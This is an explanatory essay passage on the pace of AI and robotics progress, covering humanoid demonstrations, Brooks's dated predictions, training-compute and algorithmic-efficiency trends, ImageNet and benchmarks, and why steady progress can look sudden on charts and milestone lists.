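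| Demonstration | Control | Rehearsal or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMO (2000) | People chose its actions and software kept its balance | Rehearsed shows on prepared floors |
| DARPA finals (2015) | Remote operators, over a link that DARPA interrupted on purpose | Teams had practised all but one of the tasks |
| Tesla's Optimus serving drinks (2024) | Remote operators | Live event |
| Unitree robots dancing on Chinese television (2025) | Their own software, following a stored routine | The same moves every time |
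| Beijing half-marathon (2025) | Tiangong Ultra followed a device on a human runner, and handlers accompanied the other robots | One race on a known road |
| Figure's robot at a BMW factory (2025) | Its own software, according to Figure | One task, repeated for months |

The factory trials are the best evidence that humanoids can do useful work. Figure, a California company, says that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Agility Robotics says that its humanoid Digit moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, in an area closed to people. Conventional industrial robots have long done such repetitive jobs faster.

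They do contradict Brooks's January 2026 claim that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. His other complaints are harder to dismiss. He noted that companies' plans for home robots all relied on remote operators, that the robots could not get up after falling, and that their batteries lasted minutes. ETH Zurich's four-legged robot had learned to get up by 2019, so humanoids may soon be able to as well. Brooks also quoted Agility's chief technology officer, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

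### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions of when advances in self-driving cars, robotics and space travel would happen, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Most of the predictions give a year before which the advance would not happen.

| Event | Not before | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in 2020 |
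| Taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo had 5 in 2025 and 13 to 15 areas in 2026 |
| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far off |
| Taxis that stop anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo offers something close, with remote help |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any home | 2026 | None, in Brooks's view |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | None |
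| Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 | Open |

Brooks's list has held up well as a check on other people's optimism. Companies were promising driverless taxis everywhere by about 2020, and his dates were much closer. The list is a weaker test of his own judgement, because a "not before" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens. His predictions that something would happen by a given date were riskier, and they have generally been too optimistic. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, but now says this prediction is in grave danger because hardly any city has considered a ban.

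Brooks's sceptical predictions were least accurate about taxis that stop anywhere. Passengers can already choose their destinations freely within Waymo's areas, some six years before the date he predicted, though they may have to walk a little. Brooks has a separate category for events that seem to have happened but differ from what companies originally promised, and he gives Waymo's remote staff as an example. The distinction is real, but he introduced the category seven years after making the predictions. For his prediction about 50 cities, he has relaxed his definition to include taxis with remote help, which makes him more likely to be wrong, but he still expects to be right.

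Brooks's newer predictions, for the ten years from 2026, will be harder to score. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. Robot-learning groups would dispute that, but neither side has named a task and a success rate that would settle it. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company, Robust AI, sells warehouse robots that are not humanoid. He cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That forecast is easy to doubt on scale alone, since it means about 13 million homes in four years for a product that still needs a remote operator. iRobot took more than two decades to sell 55 million much simpler machines worldwide.

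### Whether robotics sped up

The average distance between human interventions, a rough measure of progress in automated driving, gives much stronger evidence of large, sustained progress since 1995 than of a recent acceleration. Dickmanns's car averaged 9 kilometres, or 5.6 miles, in 1995. Google's project, later called Waymo, reported to California that its test drives with a human aboard averaged 1,244 miles in 2015 and 29,945 miles in 2020. The distance doubled about every 2.6 years from 1995 to 2015 and every 1.1 years from 2015 to 2020. But for 2021, when testing had expanded on difficult San Francisco streets, Waymo reported only 7,965 miles. The doubling time from 2015 to 2021 was therefore 2.2 years, only slightly shorter than before 2015. The figures are also only roughly comparable, because companies decide for themselves which interventions to count and the 1995 figure comes from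 motorways.

Much of the tenfold growth in taxi rides since 2024 has come from adding cars and cities, so it is not a good measure of capability either. Waymo's cars were already crashing much less than human drivers by 2024, when the insurance institute's data end. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the crash rate per mile is falling, so the driving has probably kept improving too.

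AI progressed faster in games than in robotics. Go programs took eight years to get from winning with a nine-stone handicap to beating Lee Sedol. Self-driving cars took 13 years to get from DARPA's closed air base to a small public taxi service, and six more to reach about a dozen cities. One reason is that game programs can practice far more. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play, while the recordings behind Physical Intelligence's first model amount to about 14 months. Driving also has a much higher standard for success. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee and still won the match. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have a serious-injury crash only about once in 5 million miles, and a taxi service has to do better than that to be considered a success.

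Robots' walking and running seem to have improved faster since about 2019 than before, judging by the difference between the falls in 2015 and the half-marathon in 2025, though the two events tested different things. Even a rough comparison like this is missing for robot hands. Google, Figure and Physical Intelligence each report success rates or counts for their own robots on tasks they chose themselves, so nobody can yet say whether dexterity is improving faster now than ten years ago.

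## Growth in computing power, data and shared benchmarks

Game programs could practise far more than robots could, and practice requires computing power and data. Both have become much more plentiful since the 1990s. Over the same period, AI researchers adopted shared tests to compare their work and found algorithms that get the same result with less arithmetic. These changes are all plausible causes of AI's recovery, but their effects are hard to separate.

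### Thirty years at one MIPS

Hans Moravec thought that hardware explained most of the slow progress before 1990. According to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions a second, for several decades, even though computers were improving quickly, because AI laboratories could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each generation gave more power per dollar, but the laboratories spent so much less on each machine that the power available to a single program hardly changed. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* points out that weapons laboratories, meanwhile, kept buying new supercomputers.

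By 1990 the price of a machine had little further to fall, so better hardware finally meant faster programs. In 2000 Moravec wrote that power had doubled yearly since 1990 and reached 1,000 MIPS. Ten doublings of 1 MIPS give 1,024, so the arithmetic works. His figures for the years between also fit:

| Year | Yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990 | Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8 | 10 |
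| 1995 | 32 | 30 |
| 1997 | 128 | Over 100 |
| 2000 | 1,024 | 1,000 |

But these are Moravec's rounded estimates, and some of his other numbers fit less well. He recalled having a 20-MIPS workstation on his desk in 1992, when yearly doubling would have given him 4 MIPS. His growth rates for power per dollar imply a gain of about 7,000 times from 1965 to 1988, while the price of a machine fell by a factor of 1,000. A typical AI computer should therefore have become about seven times faster during the "stall". That is still very little for 23 years, so his main point holds.

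Moravec's best supporting case is chess. Large companies lent chess programmers their most powerful machines or built special ones, as IBM did for Deep Blue, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades when most AI research was limited to 1 MIPS.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned whether the power of each researcher's computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it does, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thus conceded that progress also depends on how many people are trying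 things.

Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and image analysis because they thought those fields were short of computing power. They worked instead on problems limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines would not necessarily help. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a giant mistake, because most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge. But according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his own adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

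Later events mostly support Moravec's view. Language was the standard example of a problem thought to need hand-coded knowledge, but programs eventually got that knowledge by processing huge amounts of text. They also needed back-propagation and the transformer, so McCarthy was partly right that new ideas were needed.

### Training computation since 1952

MIPS is only a rough measure of how fast a computer runs, since the result depends on the test and the type of processor. For systems that learn, a better measure is training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to set the weights. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives estimates of training computation for 123 milestone systems.

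| Period | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | About 50 times |
| 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | About 2 million times |

This is an acceleration in the strict sense, because the doubling time itself became shorter. The earlier figure rests on only 19 systems spread over 58 years, but the researchers' ranges of 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months after do not overlap. The date of the change is less certain, because the researchers found no sudden jump, and starting the faster period in 2012 instead of 2010 barely affected the result.

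Faster chips explain only a small part of the later growth. Training computation doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, which multiplied it by about 40 million. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would contribute a factor of 64, and even Moravec's yearly doubling would contribute only 4,096. Developers must have got the rest by buying more chips, running them for longer and switching to processors better suited to the work. Growing budgets per system after 2010 thus added to the improvement in hardware, whereas shrinking budgets per machine had cancelled it during the stall Moravec described, which lasted until 1990.

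Trends over shorter periods are much less reliable. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, based on 15 systems. Another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, then found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because the language model GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a group of unusually large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about a hundred times more computation than other models of the time. They acknowledge that they chose the models in this group by intuition.

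Epoch AI, which Sevilla now directs, estimates that training computation has more recently grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. This is close to the rate for 2010 to 2022. Growth sped up once, around 2010, and has stayed about as fast since.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". His two general methods are search and learning, and his examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what they know about the problem. This works for a while. But if expert knowledge is worth a 30-fold increase in computing power, and power per dollar doubles every two years, a general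 method catches up in about ten years. By then the specialised program has become complicated in ways that make it hard to speed up.

Rodney Brooks replied within days, in a post called *A Better Lesson*, that people had not stopped building in knowledge. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Sutton mentions this but treats it as a minor exception. His chess example also only partly supports his argument, because Deep Blue relied on thousands of hand-made features as well as search. The trend still supports Sutton, since AlphaZero later used no human knowledge of strategy.

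The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises a different reservation in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*. He accepts the pattern but asks what range of problems it holds for. Robotics suggests one limit, since extra computation helps a learning program little when data are as scarce as they are for touch.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest of 2012 is the clearest case of old methods succeeding with more data and faster chips. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers took categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for matching pictures with queries in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed. By 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million labelled pictures in 21,841 categories.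 The contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million pictures. PASCAL VOC, the contest it was modelled on, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010.

Each picture had one correct label, even if it showed several things, so a program could name five categories and its answer counted as right if any of them matched the label. Entrants trained on the same labelled pictures, and the organisers kept the labels of the test pictures secret.

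AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, is a convolutional network. Its first layer has 96 small filters, each of which covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and so has 363 weights. The program applies each filter across the whole picture with the same weights, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it elsewhere. The first layer therefore needs only about 35,000 weights, instead of the more than 100 million it would need with separate weights for each of the 3,025 positions. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into larger patterns, and the last ones determine the category.

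Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call AlexNet's design nearly identical to one that Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Graphics processors, chips developed for video games, made it practical to train a network that size. They perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits training because most of the work consists of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics processors in five to six days.

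Trained only on the contest's pictures, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, or almost 10,000 fewer mistakes on 100,000 test pictures. The usual figure of 15 percent slightly overstates its lead because, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, the 15.3 percent came from a version with extra training data. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 percent, so the older methods seem to have stopped improving.

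*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates in later years, when nearly all the leading entries were deep networks:

| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person makes about 5 percent errors on the same task.

AlexNet did contain some newer ideas. With about 50 weights for every training picture, it could easily have memorised the pictures instead of learning what they had in common. Its designers reduced this risk by also training it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and by switching off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. Hinton's group had only just introduced this second technique, called dropout. Koch and Peterson's claim that the design offered nothing new in theory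 is fair, but AlexNet would not have won through size alone.

Deep networks had succeeded before their ImageNet win. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft applying them to speech and matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade, according to Communications of the ACM. Other networks had won traffic-sign recognition contests. The ImageNet result had more influence because the contest was large and well known, and the winning margin was hard to dismiss.

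ImageNet still depended on people to label every picture. Language models don't need such labels because they learn to predict the next word, which the text already supplies. IBM's speech group had used the same method with its 100 million words of legal documents. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion word fragments, or about 100,000 times as much text.

### How researchers came to compete on shared tests

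Until the mid-1980s DARPA had no good way to tell which of its AI projects were working. Its managers often lacked the knowledge to judge the results. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson quote, managers at review meetings relied on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers also chose the examples for their own demonstrations, as Georgetown and IBM had done in 1954.

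Speech recognition was an especially hard field to fund. John Pierce, who had chaired the review of machine translation, wrote in 1969 that it appealed to funders in much the same way as schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed funding it through a competition. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would count the words each program transcribed correctly from recordings it had not processed before. The best team would get the grant, but all the teams had to explain their methods to each other. One researcher complained that the arrangement treated them like young schoolchildren.

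Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. A rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from the company BBN, which used a hidden Markov model, the same kind of model as IBM's. The statistical program won narrowly. It won decisively the following year, when five more teams took part. Sutton tells a similar story but places the contest in the 1970s. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the two contests, scored by counting words, largely settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

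Shared benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, almost disappeared in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. They spread quickly once researchers could easily obtain the data. David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a collection of datasets that anyone could download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits this collection with helping to make benchmarks central to machine learning. Bell Labs released a collection of handwritten digits in the early 1990s, and companies such as Netflix later paid for contests. Over time, a leading benchmark score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences.

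Shared benchmarks could have sped up research in several ways. A funder could see progress without understanding the method, a newcomer could find out within days whether an idea worked, and a good result counted even if senior people disliked the approach. The last of these mattered for neural networks, which had a poor reputation in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, if it had accepted it at all. Kyunghyun Cho, also of New York University, says in the same collection that there is nothing special about academic benchmarks. Both views are hard to test because no comparable field did without benchmarks.

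### The worry about a monoculture

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks also narrowed the field. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers and researchers at large technology companies, and counted papers on five approaches among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the rival methods, including Pearl's Bayesian networks, stayed roughly level while the field grew, so their share shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop, which gives high yields but leaves little variety to fall back on.

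Their explanation starts with researchers' careers. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to take the leading method and improve it a little. Since larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, the leading method also favoured the companies with the most data and computers, which had little reason to fund riskier ideas. Qualities other than accuracy became less important. Papers in the 1980s and 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from few examples, but tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, apparently a later version of the study, adds that large networks in turn increased the reliance on scores, because they are so hard to interpret that reviewers had little else to judge them by.

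The publication counts are good evidence that research became concentrated, but not that the neglected methods would have done better with more attention. A field may concentrate on one approach because it works. Benchmarks can also break up a consensus, as they did in 1987, 1988 and 2012, when an unfashionable method publicly beat the established one. The charge that benchmarks make research conservative is more convincing for the years after 2012, when competing at the top had become expensive and an outsider could no longer win with two graphics cards.

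Small differences in score are also less reliable than rankings make them appear. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which the order of methods depended on the test set, or in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement. These problems matter little for a gap of ten percentage points, but much of the research that followed AlexNet reported far smaller gaps.

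### Better algorithms

An algorithm improves if it reaches the same result with less computation. OpenAI found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet with 1/44 of the training computation, which means efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Estimates for language models are higher and vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, examined over 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. A later estimate by Epoch AI researchers and others, using scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, is about sixfold a year. In 2025 the AI researcher Aaron Scher estimated 16 to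 60 times a year for how fast later developers catch up with a level a leading model has already reached.

The gap between these estimates grows quickly. If training a model takes 3,600 days on some machine, then two years later training an equally capable model on the same machine would take 400 days at a threefold improvement a year, 100 days at sixfold, 14 days at 16-fold and one day at 60-fold.

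The estimates differ partly because the studies define "equal ability" differently. Predicting text is a narrow skill, and training a finished model to reason or follow instructions can raise its benchmark scores without improving its predictions. Only the two higher estimates include these gains. The benchmark estimates also include the effect of better data, and developers may have prepared their models specifically for the benchmark tasks.

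Matching an existing model also takes less computation than reaching the same performance first. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation to train a large model, then 2 units to train a small one on the large model's answers. If the two do equally well on a benchmark, the computation needed appears to have fallen 50-fold. But the company could not have trained the small model this way without first training the large one. Scher's estimate is therefore useful for judging how soon an existing ability can be reproduced with little computation. The lower estimates are a better guide to how much algorithms help at the frontier, though none of them is precise.

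### Whether the causes can be separated

A small experiment in 2022 came close to separating the effect of better algorithms from the effects of more data and computing power. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network, and his laptop trained it about 3,000 times faster than the original workstation had. With modern training techniques, he cut its errors by about 60 percent using the same data and a similar network size. He concluded that reducing errors much further would take more data and a larger network, which would in turn need more computing power.

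One can try to divide the credit for progress in recent language models between computation and algorithms. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, their combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in computation. On a logarithmic scale, computation then accounts for 59 percent of the growth and algorithms for 41 percent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, computation's share falls to 47 percent, so which cause was larger depends on the estimate of efficiency used.

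The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every size, which seems to be false. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that language-model algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team tested individual improvements on small models and added estimates for others from the literature, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. With the computers of 2012, the transformer would have been a modest improvement. Its value came largely from the growth in computing power, which in turn produced larger gains because the transformer could use it.

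The effects of data and benchmarks are also hard to separate from those of the other factors. AlexNet's 60 million weights would have been useless with only PASCAL's 20,000 pictures, and ImageNet's million pictures would have been too many to train on without graphics processors. The result of the ImageNet contest then persuaded companies to buy much more computing power. Nobody can say when they would have done so if Krizhevsky had trained the same network but had no contest to enter.

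## Why steady progress can look sudden

ImageNet error rates fell sharply in 2012 after barely moving the year before. Other famous moments in AI felt just as abrupt, although the capability behind them had improved at a constant rate for decades. Steady progress can look sudden when a program reaches the level of the people it competes against, when a chart has the wrong kind of axis, when a list of events favours recent ones, or when people change what they count as AI.

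### Passing a champion

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player who is 100 points ahead expects 0.64. Suppose that a program gains a steady 50 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same.

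| Year | Program's rating minus champion's | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −600 | 0.03 |
| 8 | −400 | 0.09 |
| 12 | −200 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | +200 | 0.76 |
| 24 | +400 | 0.91 |

In the first eight years the expected score rises by only 0.08. From year 12 to year 20 it rises from 0.24 to 0.76, though the program is improving no faster. The rise is steeper for matches. If no game is drawn, the program's chance of winning a six-game match rises from 3 percent to 85 percent over those same eight years. Someone who followed only the matches would conclude that a weak program had suddenly become a strong one.

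To check whether progress was steady, we can look at ratings over a long period instead of results against one opponent. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected chess ratings from several lists and found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Progress was fairly smooth from 1985 to 2007 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The list shows nothing unusual around 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though Deep Blue ran on special hardware and was not included.

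The record has one notable jump. *Historic trends in chess AI*, from AI Impacts, the research group Grace leads, dates it to 2008 and estimates that it equaled about four years of ordinary progress. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers. Two other rating lists also show a jump at about that time without a change of hardware, so the new program must have caused part of it. Grace found no further progress between the jump and 2013. But the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, an average of 47 points a year, so neither the jump nor the standstill changed the long-term rate much.

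Chess programs also took about 50 years to get from beginner to champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program rated about 800 in 1957 and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Kasparov, had 2851. It does not use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. The dates are approximate because the 1957 rating comes from an unsourced chart by Moravec, and ratings from games between programs are not strictly comparable with human ones.

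The table below adds estimates for Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), StarCraft (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), and draughts and ImageNet (AI Impacts 2020).

| Task | Range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
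| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

These figures count against an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He holds that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is small compared with the range of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly (described in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*). But chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players, as Grace (2015) points out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's argument better, but the human range there was much narrower, because training makes people only somewhat better at naming pictures.

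Go is less clear. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes programs going from no wins against professionals in fair games to overwhelming champion in six months, after much more gradual progress. Grace had found that programs improved by about one stone a year on average over three decades, though somewhat unevenly. In prize matches against strong young players, the smallest handicap programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same during another three-year period.

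Crazy Stone needed a four-stone handicap against a professional in 2013. At one stone a year, programs would have reached even terms in about 2017, so AlphaGo's win in 2016 was roughly a year early. AlphaGo was probably further ahead of the trend than that, because Lee Sedol was much stronger than most professionals. Even so, its win came much closer to the date the trend implied than to the dates most people had forecast.

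### Constant doubling on an ordinary chart

A quantity that doubles at a constant rate always seems to have started growing quickly only recently. The table tracks a quantity that doubles every two years, as plotted on two charts, each 100 millimetres tall.

| Year | Value | Height on a chart ending in year 20 | Height on a chart ending in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0.0001 mm |
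| 10 | 32 | 3 mm | 0.003 mm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 30 | 32,768 | | 3 mm |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | | 100 mm |

On the first chart, almost all the growth comes after year 10. On the second, the growth shown on the first is too small to see, and the explosion starts after year 30. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), who believes that technological change is accelerating towards a "singularity" around 2045, remarked that on an ordinary graph of his own data, "it looks like everything just happened". But he also wrote that many trends were approaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that an exponential curve has no knee. When he drew the same curve with four vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

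On a logarithmic axis, each doubling takes up the same height, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line instead of a sudden rise. The line bends upwards only if the doubling time gets shorter. The line for training computation bends upwards around 2010, when its doubling time became much shorter.

Whether progress looks sudden depends on the measure as well as the axis. As a chess computer's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its Elo rating rises by roughly equal steps. Grace concludes that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by another. A fixed rise in translation accuracy may also be worth more at 90 percent than at 30 percent, so a flattening accuracy curve can hide a growing benefit to users. Anyone who claims that progress accelerated should therefore name the measure and explain why it matters.

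A straight line on a logarithmic chart also reveals little about how long the growth will last. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that real growth processes follow S-curves, which start almost exponentially and then level off at a ceiling. When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher, so early data can hardly distinguish the two and are a poor guide to the ceiling. Modis's own method gave a maximum world population of 9 billion from twentieth-century figures and 1,750 billion from figures going back to the time of Christ. He also expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to level off for a time at 33 percent of the population, a level it has long since passed.

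### What lists of milestones leave out

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a set of lists of important events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, with steadily shrinking gaps between them. A list can show this pattern even if nothing accelerated. People know more about recent times and divide them more finely, so someone might pick events from 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps would be 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 years, each a tenth of the one before. Someone picking events the same way in 1500 would have found an acceleration leading up to 1500.

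Such a list gives a straight line when the gap is plotted against the time before the present, with both axes logarithmic. When Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) extended Kurzweil's line, the singularity seemed due immediately instead of in 40 years. Kurzweil replied that extending a chart with two logarithmic axes is not valid. He was right, but this also means the chart cannot support a forecast.

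Critics had also accused Kurzweil of picking events to fit. He replied that he had used many separate lists, including Carl Sagan's and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, by people who mostly had no interest in acceleration. Modis, who had collected the lists, said they were less independent than they seemed. One had come to him without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists had influenced both. Kurzweil then counted Modis's average of 13 lists as a further list and claimed 15 independent sources. This was clearly a mistake, because an average adds no new evidence. Even fully independent lists could share a bias towards recent events, which is a more basic problem. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* analyses Kurzweil's series with more careful mathematics and treats the acceleration as real, but mathematics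 cannot correct for how people chose the events.

Histories of AI also leave out some research. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) converted 16 illustrations of AI's rises and falls to a common scale. Combined, the illustrations show a winter from 1995 to 2010, and none includes the Semantic Web. Tim Berners-Lee and others promoted the Semantic Web from 2001 as a plan to label information on web pages so that programs could reason about it. For instance, a clinic's website might mark its opening hours and free appointments in a standard format so that a "software agent" could find a suitable clinic and book a visit. The idea produced a research boom between 2000 and 2010 and then faded. The standard classification of computer science lists the Semantic Web under information systems, not AI.

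Leaving out such an effort makes the years before 2010 look emptier and the later rise steeper. The evidence for this is limited, because Hyvönen works on the Semantic Web himself, and a historian could reasonably omit a project that never delivered its main promise. The scale also stretches every history to the same extremes, even if the original drawing showed only mild swings. But 15 of the 16 illustrations date from 2017 or later, after deep learning had succeeded, so hindsight probably influenced what they included.

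Choosing which events to count can make progress look cyclical as well as accelerating. In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) finds that dramatic successes in AI met waves of philosophical criticism in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three dates give only two intervals, far too few to establish a cycle, and Hubert Dreyfus published the main criticism in the first wave in 1965, seven years after the date given for that wave.

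Grace advises trusting tests that people set before they knew the results. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, SAT solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem. João Marques-Silva, who builds such solvers, had earlier chosen formulas to illustrate fast progress. The time needed to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a 16,000-fold improvement. The difference comes partly from his choice of formulas and partly from the first clause-learning solvers, which appeared in the 1990s. Even his list includes a formula that no solver finished within 3,000 seconds in any year up to 2001.

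### Changes in what counts as AI

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, observed that whenever somebody made a computer do something that had seemed to require intelligence, critics replied that it was not real thinking. People now call this the AI effect. It hides progress because people stop counting solved problems as AI, and the remaining ones make AI look as far away as ever.

Researchers contributed to this effect by avoiding the name "artificial intelligence". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls being advised to leave the term out of her job applications when she finished her doctorate in 1990. Once the name became popular again, people also used it for work they had been calling machine learning. Suppose researchers make ten useful advances every decade, but people call two of them AI in the 1990s and eight in the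 2010s. A history that counted only the advances called AI would show progress becoming four times as fast. To avoid this error, a historian has to follow a particular task, such as transcribing speech, regardless of what people called the work.

Mitchell warns about the opposite mistake of treating success at one narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She gives Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as examples. Dreyfus had called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Anyone who reasons this way will mistake a jump in one skill for a jump in general intelligence.

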